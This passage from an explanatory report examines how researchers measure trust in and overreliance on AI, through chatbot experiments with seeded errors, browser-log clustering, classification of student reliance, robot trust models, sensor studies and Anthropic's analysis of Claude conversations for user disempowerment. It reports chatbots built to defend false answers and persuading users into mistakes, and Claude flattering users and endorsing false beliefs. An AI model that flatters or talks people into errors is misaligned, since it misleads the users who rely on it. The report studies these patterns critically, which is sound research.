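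Participants trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the habit of assuming that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. Participants did not choose their version, so the difference in trust can be put down to the assistant's manner. Both versions were equally accurate, so the extra trust was unjustified.

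Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned people to a warm or a neutral chatbot, and participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large, though less certain, so warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree in general. It had no measurable effect on how often they opened other pages, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. A chatbot's manner may therefore change how readily people accept its answers without visibly changing how much they check them.

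McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that a warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among participants who pressed a verification button. Nearly half pressed it when doing so was optional. Liao and Sundar conclude that acting on the chance to verify false information makes it less credible.

However, the participants who pressed the optional button chose to do so. Suppose half of those offered it were sceptical from the start and rated the answer's credibility 3 out of 7, while the other half rated it 5. If only the sceptics pressed the button, the ratings of those who checked would be two points lower than the ratings of those who didn't, even if pressing it had no effect. Knor and colleagues' finding about scepticism makes this a real possibility. The required button avoids the problem because the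 experimenters decided who would press it. A fair test would compare everyone given the required button with everyone given no way to check, but McVerry describes all the users who clicked as one group.

The effect of checking on trust presumably depends on what the check finds. Every answer in the experiment was false, so every accurate check showed people that the answer had no support, which would probably lower their trust in it. If the assistant had been accurate, the same button might have raised trust.

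Mistakes may also lower trust more than successes raise it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some versions missed an invalid choice. The mistake was always corrected before the end, sometimes with the help of an AI assistant. Seeing the mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser, but seeing the AI help correct it did not raise their trust in the AI. The study covered a single session and participants did not interact with the AI directly, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

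### What a missing check says about trust

Trust can therefore affect checking, and checking can affect trust, and the two effects can cancel out in a survey. Distrust leads some people to check. Some of them find that the system is usually right and come to trust it, perhaps while still checking. Others find mistakes and continue to distrust it. A researcher who surveyed all of them on the same day could find a correlation near zero, as Pyae did, even if trust and checking strongly affected each other in every one of them.

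If Yazan's result holds elsewhere, a detector that treated an unchecked answer as a sign of trust would still do better than chance. For example, half of all users might be one standard deviation above average in trust and half one below. If users of average trust check 55% of answers, the approximation used earlier implies that the trusting half would check about 35% and the distrustful half about 74%. A user who left an answer unchecked would then have about a 71% chance of being in the trusting half. That figure is too high for real users, because most are closer to average in trust. It also assumes that the detector records every check, including offline ones such as reading a leaflet.

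Watching the same person for longer would not help much. Most of Yazan's participants either always checked or never did, so a second unchecked answer from one of them adds little to the first. We might infer a firm habit from six unchecked answers, but not whether it came from trust, haste or indifference to a ten-pence reward.

A change in someone's habits is more informative, but it can also have several explanations. Suppose Omar opened the policy document for nearly every claim in January and for one in five by June. He may have compared two hundred recommendations with the documents, found few mistakes and started checking less often. In that case his trust is high because he checked, and he has the same kind of evidence that Ines has about her assistant. Or he may have been given twice as many claims, or moved to bicycle claims, where a mistake costs little. His employer could rule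 out the last two explanations using its records of his workload and the sums involved. To find out whether his trust had changed, it would have to ask him how much he trusted the system, preferably in January as well as in June.

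## Can overreliance be detected from clicks, pauses and pasted text?

Besides recording whether Omar opens the policy document, his employer could log how long he looks at a claim before reading the AI's recommendation, how he scrolls, and whether he rewrites the AI's reasons or pastes them into his report unchanged. If people who catch the AI's mistakes do these things differently from people who pass the mistakes on, a program might detect overreliance while they are still working. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for such differences in the browser logs of 77 participants.

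### Three tasks with seeded errors

The participants came from two universities and were 22 years old on average. They worked on their own computers, with the task on one half of the screen and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the other. A browser extension logged their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, highlighting, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to make particular mistakes and to defend them if anyone objected.

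In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival, once on the moon and once in a desert. They had the chatbot's help for only one of the rankings. Experts had placed a box of matches last on the moon, but the chatbot placed it third. In the second task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's own summary contained 11 small errors, such as that sneezing flushes out cells rather than particulates. In the third task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot prepared with 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. Participants could check the ranking using common sense, the summary by rereading the article and the travel advice by searching the web. They had 15 minutes for each piece of work.

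For the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score was the share of seeded errors that appeared in the participant's text. For the ranking task, it was how much further the participant's ranking was from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it.

These scores depend on more than how carefully people checked. In the trip task, the chatbot gave its false details only when a participant asked about the relevant topic, so someone who asked little and wrote little could score low without checking anything. In the ranking task, the score also depends on what people already know. Anyone who copied the chatbot's moon ranking exactly would be about six places away from the experts' ranking per item, on average. Copying would therefore add three places of error for a participant who would have been three places out alone, but only one for a participant who would have been five places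 out. This fits the stricter definition of overreliance, which requires that the person would have done better alone, but it gives different scores to two people who behaved identically.

### From clicks to clusters

After discarding incomplete logs, Liu and colleagues had 62 for the ranking, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They analysed them in five steps:

1. They cut each log into windows of six different lengths, from 10 to 60 seconds. Each window started one second after the one before, so neighbouring windows overlapped almost completely.
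2. They turned every action in a window into 37 numbers, which recorded its type, its time, the page it happened on and details such as the length of a pasted text.
3. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, to reduce each window to 64 numbers. Windows with similar sequences of actions should get similar numbers.
4. They used a clustering program to group similar windows.
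5. They gave every window the overreliance score of the whole task it came from, and looked for clusters in which the scores were unusually high or low.

This produced 154 clusters, of which 54 passed the researchers' reliability tests. Scores in 18 of the 54 differed significantly from those in the rest of the data. To interpret the clusters, the researchers read the 20 windows nearest the centre of each and compared them with participants' written accounts of how they had reached their answers.

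### The five patterns

| Behaviour | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes followed by typing or deleting |
| Reading at the start | Summary and trip | Not found | Scrolling through the task page, with pauses, within the first half-minute or so |
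| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Going back to the chatbot for each item, with three or four switches in ten seconds | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking the items without going back |
| Finding a place and editing | Summary | Scrolling and moving the mouse at the same time, then copying or pasting a long passage | Small, separate edits at exact places |
| Pausing before writing to the chatbot | Ranking | A long pause on the task page, then typing and deleting a message to the chatbot | Not found |

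People who repeated few of the chatbot's errors often formed some idea of the answer first, and several wrote that they had started with a rough outline in mind. One participant with a high overreliance score wrote that they had given the chatbot the article, skimmed the summary and found it basically consistent.

In the last pattern, nine participants paused, apparently in doubt, and then wrote to the chatbot. Their messages included "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" The second is a strong objection to taking matches. Surprisingly, these participants had high overreliance scores, and the pattern never appeared in a cluster with low scores. One participant recalled discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

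Liu and colleagues explain this as monitoring without control. The participants noticed that something might be wrong but did not check it with another source. However, the rules of the ranking task barred outside information, so participants could consult only their own knowledge and a chatbot instructed to maintain its position. The scoring may also have contributed. People who know that the moon has no air probably rank the items well on their own, so they lose more than others when the chatbot persuades them to change their rankings.

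Either way, the pattern suggests that follow-up questions aren't always a form of checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends tracking both clicks on sources and follow-up questions, and suggests that little verification combined with high reliance may signal overreliance. A program that treated the question about air as verification would have classed these nine people as careful. With a chatbot that gave in more easily, though, the same behaviour might have accompanied a low score.

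### How much the clusters can show

Each window gets the score for the whole task, which may have little to do with what happened in those seconds. Suppose a participant spends ten minutes checking the chatbot's summary line by line, runs short of time and pastes in the last paragraph unread, with three of the 11 errors in it. All her windows get a score of 0.27, including those from when she was checking carefully. The analysis can therefore show that people who acted in a certain way at some point tended to do well or badly overall, but not which of her actions let the errors through.

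The overlap between windows makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A single ten-second pause appears in full in 41 50-second windows, all from the same person and all with the same score. A statistical test that treats these windows as separate observations will easily find a significant difference between a cluster and the rest, even if the cluster contains just a few people who happened to score high. If the windows were independent, we would expect two or three of the 54 clusters to differ from the rest by chance. Eighteen did, but we can't tell how many of those would remain if the test counted people instead of windows. The pattern of returning to the chatbot for each item, for instance, came from a cluster of seven people.

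The reliability tests were also easy to pass. Liu and colleagues kept a cluster if its scores did not differ significantly between the training data and the test data, and if the two averages were less than 0.15 apart on the zero-to-one scale. But a small sample can fail to show a real difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the scores are alike. A cluster unrelated to overreliance would also tend to pass both tests, because its training and test windows would both have roughly average scores. That may be why two thirds of the clusters that passed were not significantly associated with overreliance.

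Copying and pasting is linked to the score partly because of how the score is calculated. A seeded error counts when it appears in the final text, and pasting the chatbot's paragraphs is the quickest way to put it there. The log therefore helps to show how the errors got in, but not whether the participant judged the text before pasting it. The measures of AI influence explored in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which are based on similarity between texts, have the same limitation.

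None of the five patterns appeared in all three tasks, and only reading at the start appeared in two, so a detector trained on trip planning might be useless for summaries. Participants also rated their trust in the system in a questionnaire after each task, but the study linked the patterns to seeded errors, not to those ratings, so they are at most signs of overreliance, not trust. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to develop a predictive model, and that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce some of the same behaviour.

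### Patterns as a prompt for help

They propose using the patterns as soft triggers, meaning that a pattern would prompt the system to offer help without anyone concluding that the user is overreliant. They suggest a different kind of help for each:

- When someone keeps copying and pasting, the system could highlight the names and numbers in the pasted text, look for supporting evidence and show how confident it is in each.
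- When someone writes to the chatbot after barely looking at the task, it could show an outline of the task or ask them to confirm a short statement of its goals.
- When someone keeps switching between the task and the chatbot, it could invite them to list all their questions first and then group them.
- When someone scrolls fast and pastes long passages, it could split the text into small pieces for approval and slow the scrolling down.
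- When someone sends the chatbot several similar messages, it could show them the trail of questions, point them to other sources, or have the chatbot ask questions in place of giving answers.

The last proposal suits the people who argued about the matches, because it would send them away from the source that was misleading them. It would work only where people can consult other sources, which the ranking task did not allow.

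A trigger is less useful the more often it goes off for people who don't need help. Suppose 20 of 100 users are passing on the AI's mistakes, and a trigger goes off for 14 of them and for 24 of the other 80. Then 24 of the 38 people who get help don't need it. If the help is highlighted numbers, they lose a second or two, and some may find a mistake anyway. If the system slows their scrolling, they will probably look for a way to turn it off. A weak detector can therefore be good enough for soft triggers, as long as the help barely interrupts people. Liu and colleagues add that the thresholds should depend on the context, because the same behaviour may be riskier for some users or tasks than for others.

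### Reliance without an initial answer

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) devised a way to classify reliance among students who are learning something new and may have no initial answer to record. Their data come from autumn 2023, when many students had little experience of ChatGPT, so the frequencies are weak evidence about students today, but researchers can still apply the method to newer records.

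At an American university, ChatGPT-4 replaced the human peers who usually led study sessions in introductory science and economics courses. For 30 minutes, students could use it while they worked on quiz problems. Of the 216 students assigned to use it, 182 did so for at least one problem. The researchers treated each student's exchange about one problem as a conversation, which gave them 315 conversations, and asked four yes-or-no questions about each:

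- Was ChatGPT's reply factually correct?
- Did it address the student's question?
- Did the student follow it?
- Was the student's final answer right?

Four such questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, but the researchers counted every incorrect reply as irrelevant, which leaves 12.

| ChatGPT's reply | Did the student follow it? | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
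| Correct and relevant | Yes | Appropriate reliance: 65 | Failed application: 66 |
| Correct and relevant | No | Independent success: 35 | Inappropriate self-reliance: 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | Yes | Semi-dependent: 1 | Inappropriate reliance: 1 |
| Correct but irrelevant | No | Self-corrected success: 6 | Unguided failure: 39 |
| Incorrect | Yes | Serendipitous success: 17 | Inappropriate reliance: 13 |
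| Incorrect | No | Self-corrected success: 9 | Total failure: 17 |

The most valuable category is probably failed application, in which students follow correct and relevant help but still get the problem wrong. This happened to half of the students who followed such help, yet the usual reliance formulas don't isolate these cases. These students needed to understand the help better, and advising them to change how much they trusted ChatGPT would not have achieved this.

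Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on AI, partly because far more of them failed after ignoring good help (46) than after following incorrect help (13). But ChatGPT gave correct and relevant help 212 times and incorrect replies only 56 times, so students had many more chances to ignore good help. As a share of those replies, the two kinds of failure were about equally common, at 22% and 23%. The figures give little evidence that students could tell good help from bad, since they followed 54% of incorrect replies and 62% of correct and relevant ones, and with so few incorrect replies that difference could easily be due to chance.

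Like other methods that don't record an initial answer, the code can't show whether the help changed anything. It would count Ruth as appropriately reliant on the assistant, even though she learned nothing new from it.

### Who decided what counted as following?

Another language model, GPT-4o, answered the first three of the four questions. Human experts labelled 30 cases, gave the model between three and five of them as examples, and compared its labels with their own on the rest. The labels agreed more than 85% of the time, but with about 27 cases to compare, the true rate could be below 70%.

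Some of the labels may not mean what they seem to. Students who followed an incorrect reply got the problem right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for students who followed a correct one. The difference is too small to mean much by itself, but we would expect a large difference in the other direction. One of the published examples suggests a reason. ChatGPT gave two results for the same calculation, −617.00 and −618.67, and its reply counted as incorrect because it contradicted itself. The second result is right, so a student who chose it would be labelled as following an incorrect reply despite answering correctly.

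"Following" is just as hard to define precisely. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy and received it, but then divided by 20 instead of 293, probably because they forgot to convert 20 degrees Celsius to kelvin. Zheng and colleagues present this as an example of failed application, which by definition means that the student followed the help, yet they also say that the student "did not follow it". Both descriptions make sense, because the student used the formula but misapplied it. If the researchers can describe one case in both ways, the model presumably had similar trouble with others.

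### Predicting who follows the AI

Zheng and colleagues then trained five kinds of program to predict whether a student would follow ChatGPT. They used 80% of the conversations for training and the rest for testing. Some versions used behaviour, such as how long the conversation lasted, how complex its language was and how closely the student's messages resembled the quiz question. Others used a numerical summary of the text, or both.

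Always guessing that the student followed would be right about 52% of the time. Three of the 15 program versions tied for the best accuracy, 77.8%. Two of these used both behaviour and text, and one used behaviour alone. The best version using text alone reached 71.4%.

The test set had about 63 conversations, so 77.8% means 49 correct predictions, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 86%. That is better than guessing, but the best program overall got only four more conversations right than the best program using text alone. Choosing the highest of 15 results from one small test set also makes the best one look a little better than it is.

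The researchers divided the data at random by conversation, so one student's conversations could appear in both the training set and the test set. The 95 students with at least two conversations accounted for 72% of all conversations. A program might partly have learned to recognise a student's way of writing and whether that student had followed ChatGPT before, so its accuracy could be lower for a new class of students. To find out, the researchers would have to keep each student's conversations in one set.

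The strongest predictor of whether a student followed ChatGPT was how closely the student's messages resembled the quiz question. Longer and more complex conversations also predicted following. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the students who spend longer in conversation are those who trust and lean on ChatGPT, but a hard problem would also take longer and leave the student with fewer alternatives to following it. Resemblance to the quiz question may predict following for a simpler reason. If a student pastes in the whole question, ChatGPT can give a complete solution, and a labeller can easily see whether the student's final answer matches it. If she asks only what a term means, following the reply is harder both to do and to recognise. Since GPT-4o supplied the labels, the programs learned to predict its judgements, including any tendency to see following more readily in some conversations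 than in others.

Even a perfect program of this kind would not detect overreliance, because following ChatGPT was appropriate in many of these cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their programs don't separate appropriate from inappropriate reliance, but they infer that the 87 students who used ChatGPT for only one problem had little trust in it. Some of those students may have distrusted it, but the researchers also suggest that others already knew the material, and they report that slow internet connections sometimes caused disruption.

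### Trust as a hidden state

Engineers who design robots to work with people have been estimating trust from behaviour for longer. They treat trust as a hidden state, which the robot can't observe but can estimate and revise after each event. One of the best-known versions is OPTIMo, which *TIP* (2023), a later model for teams of people and robots, credits to Xu and Dudek. According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), OPTIMo uses four kinds of evidence: whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether the person reported a change in trust, and how much trust they reported overall.

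*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) presents a related model called trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or "partially observable Markov decision process", is a mathematical method of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. In the experiment, a robot cleared objects such as water bottles and wine glasses from a table while a person watched and could step in. Estimated trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. The robot can use this estimate to predict how likely the person is to step in next time, and plan accordingly.

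A simplified calculation shows how such a model infers trust from behaviour. Suppose half of all people trust the robot. Those who trust it let it pick up a wine glass 90% of the time, and the others let it do so 50% of the time. If a person doesn't step in, the chance that they trust the robot rises from 50% to 64%. But if distrustful people are often too busy to step in, and so let the robot continue 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 53%. The person did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how distrustful people behave.

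Researchers disagree about that assumption. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes two models of what people do when they distrust a robot's advice. In one they ignore it, and in the other they do the opposite. If a robot recommends a left turn and the driver takes it, the turn is strong evidence of trust under the second model, because a distrustful driver would have turned right. It is weaker evidence under the first, because a distrustful driver may have been going left anyway.

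To set such assumptions, a model needs some other measure of trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a questionnaire with a seven-point scale, and OPTIMo uses reports the person gives while working. These models learn how behaviour relates to reported trust and use this to estimate trust between reports, so they don't rely on behaviour alone.

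This approach would be harder to apply to chatbots. A person can see a robot drop a glass, and the robot can record that it did. But someone who gets a wrong date from a chatbot may never find out, and then the program has no record of an error that should have lowered the user's trust.

### Eye movements, skin and faces

Some researchers add sensors to try to capture what clicks leave out. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 40 people read health information from human professionals and from a language model. Labels named the source, sometimes falsely. Participants rated their trust in each text while instruments recorded their eye movements, pupil size, heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature. From these signals, one program classified trust as high or low with 73% accuracy. Another predicted the trust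 scores and accounted for about a third of their variation.

These results are promising, but the program may have detected something other than trust. The source and label of a text affected both people's trust and the signals. A program that could partly infer the kind of text from a reader's eyes would therefore predict trust better than chance, even if the signals contained no other information about the reader's attitude. Sun and colleagues' programs could identify the source of a text with 65% accuracy.

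In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, Shamszare and Choudhury (2025) tried to predict whether people would choose a recommendation from an AI or from a human, using video of their faces and the electrical conductance of their skin. Sixty participants made these choices in an app about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The researchers report predicting the choices with 83% accuracy from signals recorded between three and six seconds earlier.

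But the test set had only 12 decisions, so 83% means ten correct predictions. Eight of the 12 participants had chosen the AI, so a program that ignored the sensors and always guessed "AI" would have been right eight times. Shamszare and Choudhury compared their programs with one that always guessed "human" and was right only four times, which made the sensors look much more informative. They also conclude that combining the face and skin signals improved the predictions, but their chosen program for faces alone also got ten right, and some others got 11. They use "trust" to mean choosing one recommendation over another, which this report calls reliance.

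Other sensor studies give similarly modest results. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites accuracies of 68% for heart signals and 69% for skin conductance, and concludes that no single signal is perfectly reliable. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment with music recommendations, in which brain activity and pupil size were related to how accurate the system was and how much people expected to like the next piece. The system's accuracy and people's expectations probably influence trust, but they are not the same as trust.

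Sun and colleagues point out that people's reports about their own trust can be biased, which is one reason for using sensors. But researchers still need those reports to train and test the program. If participants overstate their trust to please the experimenter, a program that matches their ratings perfectly will produce estimates that are too high.

Sensors may be more useful for detecting something less elusive than trust, such as whether a reader is struggling. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Maes and Amores, 2026) describes an AI assistant that follows a reader's eye movements, identifies passages that seem to have caused difficulty and offers help with them afterwards. In a study of 36 people, participants recalled more of what they had read with this assistant than with one that received only text. The gaze-based assistant sometimes misread their eye movements, which participants described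 as a problem. But its designers have a way to find such mistakes, because readers can usually tell the assistant that they understood a passage.

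## Can trust and dependence be read from conversations and usage records?

Users often tell an AI system about thoughts and feelings that sensors can't detect. For example, a user might write that they trust its judgement more than their own, or that they can't get through the day without it. A company that runs a chatbot can search millions of conversations for such statements without recruiting participants.

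For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1,499,397 conversations with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and so could use records that outsiders can't see. The team set out to study disempowerment rather than to measure trust. They defined disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs, or making value judgements or taking actions that don't fit one's own values. They looked for deference and dependence because these might make disempowerment more likely.

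### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

Language models did the reading, in four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with no apparent bearing on disempowerment, such as requests to fix code or look up a fact. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.
3. Where Opus found a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened.
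4. Opus described the behaviour it had rated, a clustering program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers could then study patterns without reading users' messages.

Three of the seven scales rate the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four rate what the researchers call amplifying factors: authority projection, attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability.

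The first step probably removes many conversations that show ordinary reliance. Haiku had instructions to keep anything doubtful, but also to discard explanations and simple requests for information. It could easily have discarded Karl's question about the two medicines, along with the same question from Ruth, Daniel and Ines. The researchers tested the step on 5,000 other conversations and found that Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This test compares one Claude model with another, so it can't reveal conversations that both would miss.

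### The scales for authority and dependence

| Level | Authority projection | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | Treats the AI as a tool or peer and disagrees freely | Uses the AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it |
| Mild | Occasionally treats the AI as an authority in one field ("you're the expert on this") | Checks with the AI out of habit, or feels some discomfort without it ("I feel weird doing this without you") |
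| Moderate | Regularly places the AI's judgement above their own ("you know better than me") | Has difficulty functioning without the AI and feels distress when it is unavailable ("I can't handle this on my own") |
| Severe | Treats the AI as a sovereign or divine authority ("I submit to your wisdom completely") | Cannot function without the AI ("I can't get through my day without you") |

Opus is instructed to base both ratings on what users state, and not to treat long conversations or heavy use as evidence of a problem. On the authority scale, someone who asks for help with decisions 20 times but never calls the AI's judgement superior should be rated "none". On the dependency scale, Opus has to rely on what users report about managing without the AI.

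In one example from the instructions, rated mild, a medical student says he tried to revise cardiology alone and kept wanting to ask the AI about every concept. In another, rated severe, a user says they had to stop themselves from asking the AI what to have for lunch, and no longer trust their own judgement on anything.

These rules sensibly keep Opus from labelling every frequent user as dependent. They also mean that the scales directly measure what users declare, and that dependence itself still has to be inferred.

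The scale for distorted actions doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only choices that involve a person's values. A student who submits a science paper written entirely by Claude is rated "none", while one who does the same with an ethics paper is rated "mild". Hossain and Nawmi would classify both as dependent reliance.

### Potential and actual distortion

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what the user's values are or what the user did next. In its summary of the study, Anthropic likewise says that it sees only snapshots of what people do with Claude and can't confirm harm from them. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Even an excellent doctor therefore has the potential to disempower a patient,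 but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses this power. Similarly, a conversation rated as having severe potential can still have a good outcome. They also say that deference is not a problem in itself.

Some conversations contain signs of actual distortion. To find distorted beliefs, the researchers looked for users who had adopted a false belief during the conversation or acted on one, for example by ending a relationship because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. To find distorted actions, they looked for regret that users linked to the AI's influence. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and later said "it wasn't me". Regret alone did not count, because people also regret decisions they make by themselves.

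Such signs appear only if the user comes back and says something, so the record misses anyone who sends the message, regrets it and never returns. The researchers conclude that their figures are probably lower bounds, but this holds only if Opus missed more real cases than it wrongly identified. They had adjusted its instructions for detecting actual distortion using only a handful of known examples.

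Opus also has to judge which beliefs are false from its own sense of the scientific consensus. It should recognise the problem when Claude confirms that a user is a prophet. A plausible but wrong answer about a drug dose is harder to spot, especially if Opus has learned the same mistake as the Claude model that gave the answer. Most of the distortion Opus found came from Claude flattering users and agreeing with what they already believed, and fabricated information was rare. That may be accurate, but plausible fabrications are also what Opus is most likely to miss. They matter most for people who use AI to find things out, such as Ines and Karl, who had no beliefs about the medicines for an assistant to agree with.

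### How common the signs are

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The paper shows the rates for authority projection and dependency only in a chart, but the technology news site The Decoder gives them as 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 2,500, respectively. The Decoder doesn't specify the severity level, but these are presumably rates for severe cases, because its figure for vulnerability, 1 in 300, matches the paper's rate for severe vulnerability.

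| Rating by Opus | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs of actual distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of actual distorted actions | 0.018% | 270 |
| Reliance and dependency, presumably severe | 0.040% | 600 |
| Authority projection, presumably severe | 0.026% | 380 |

Opus checked moderate as well as severe cases for actual distortion, and the moderate cases are more numerous, so dividing the second row by the first does not show that most of the severe potential came true. Opus found no signs of actual distortion in value judgements.

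Counting moderate cases as well as severe ones also raises the rate of dependency. The researchers' summaries of moderate and severe cases drew on 3,850 conversations for dependency and 539 for authority projection. If these are all the cases in the sample, the rates are about 1 in 390 for dependency and 1 in 2,800 for authority projection.

The potential for distortion varied greatly by topic. It was moderate or severe, for some kind of distortion, in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health and 5% of those about society and culture. The share was below 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations.

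All these figures count conversations, not people. Suppose 10,000 people each have five conversations a week. At a rate of 1 in 2,500, 20 of the 50,000 conversations would show severe dependency. They could come from 20 people who each mentioned it once, or from four people who mentioned it in every conversation. An employer or a health service would want to know which, but the study can't distinguish the two cases.

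### Approval from the user

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but a thumbs-up does not necessarily show trust. Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 conversations in which users rated replies between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

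The rate of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but below average where they showed signs of a distorted action, and those signs usually included regret. This suggests that people approve of a conversation that has misled them until they find out. A thumbs-up records satisfaction at the time, so it may well accompany trust, but it doesn't show that the trust was deserved.

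Timing may explain part of the higher approval of conversations with potential for distortion. These conversations became more common between December 2024 and October 2025, while the overall share of positive ratings rose from 73% to 84%, so a disproportionate number of them come from months with higher approval overall. But even if all of them dated from June 2025 or later, timing would add only about three percentage points.

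### Fifty conversations and one human reader

To check Opus's ratings, a human reader rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus gave the same rating in 260 cases (74%) and was one level away in another 77, so 96% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. Agreement was highest on authority projection, dependency and attachment, and lower on distorted actions.

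Being within one level is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation mild would meet it whenever the human rating was none, mild or moderate, and would fail only on severe cases. In ordinary use, where about one conversation in 2,500 shows severe dependency, such a program would be within one level 99.96% of the time without detecting anything. It would have done worse on the 50 test conversations, because the researchers deliberately included extra severe cases. But the overall figure doesn't show how many of the severe cases Opus recognised as severe.

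Mistakes between neighbouring levels can also distort the published rates. The figures above imply about 3,250 conversations with moderate dependency and 600 with severe dependency. If Opus wrongly rated a tenth of 3,250 moderate cases as severe, those 325 errors would make up more than half of the 600. Opus could also have wrongly rated some of the far more numerous ordinary conversations as severe, and a test on 50 conversations is much too small to rule out such errors.

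The comparison is also limited to 50 English conversations from users who had chosen to rate Claude. With only one human reader, we can't tell whether the 90 mismatches were mistakes by Opus or cases on which two people would also have disagreed. Alnasser and colleagues had two experts label whether a chatbot had kept its claim, which seems a simpler question, and the experts often disagreed.

Even perfect agreement between Opus and the human reader would show only that Opus applies the written rules as a person would. The human reader saw the same transcripts as Opus and had no other information about what the users could do without Claude. To test whether the ratings identify dependence, researchers would have to find out how some of these users managed when they had to work without Claude.

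### Silent dependence

A hypothetical user, Nora, has used an AI to interpret her statistics for two years and can no longer read a regression table by herself. She hasn't noticed, because she has never had to try. Her messages are short and businesslike. She pastes in a table and asks what the coefficients mean. Opus would rate each of these conversations as none for dependency, if they passed Haiku's filter at all. The medical student who worries about revising without the AI gets a higher rating, although he can still do it and monitors his reliance. On this scale, people who monitor their dependence can get higher dependency ratings than those who have stopped monitoring it.

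The scale is also more likely to detect dependency in people who have long conversations. In the group of conversations that best illustrates severe dependency, users exchanged between 40 and more than 300 messages with Claude about health, legal problems, parenting, work and daily routine. Some asked whether to shower or eat first. Someone equally dependent who opens a new conversation for each question would leave 40 short transcripts, none of which looks alarming. One example of moderate dependency in Opus's instructions describes 15 to 20 conversations over three months, but Opus is given only one conversation at a time and has no information about the others unless the user mentions them.

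Some users in the moderate group show dependence on AI for knowledge. They asked Claude what to take each morning, whether they could eat a particular food and whether to call an ambulance, often several times a day. Most still had some contact with doctors but put off consulting them. Their questions resemble Karl's, but their dependence was visible because they asked so often within one conversation and said things like "better to ask you". Karl asked only once, which isn't enough to tell whether he had anyone else to ask.

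What users say about themselves is also hard to compare over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe amplifying factors rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and vulnerability rose most. The researchers offer several explanations, including that users became more comfortable talking about their difficulties and that different people began to leave ratings, but they can't separate these explanations. If people become more candid, a method based on what they say will show more dependence even if nobody has become more dependent.

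Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users, following them across several conversations and running randomised trials. They mention a 2025 study by Phang and colleagues that combined an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a trial. That study was about emotional wellbeing, but the same combination would suit research on knowledge, because a trial can measure how AI use affects people who never talk about those effects.

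### Titles, role-play and "are you sure?"

The authority projection scale comes close to estimating trust from the wording of a conversation. It records phrases that place the AI above the user, and researchers may infer from these that the user trusts or defers to the AI. The descriptions of the conversations it flagged give several reasons for caution.

The most common pattern was to treat Claude as an expert or mentor, with titles such as "Sensei" or "Maestro". In the second most common, users placed themselves above Claude and made it call them "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Opus picked out these cases even though its instructions were to rate them as "none". Some of the severe cases involved role-play, and 15 to 20 involved phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" inside code or Claude's own replies. Opus evidently gives a high rating to words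 like "master" regardless of who says them to whom or whether they are sincere.

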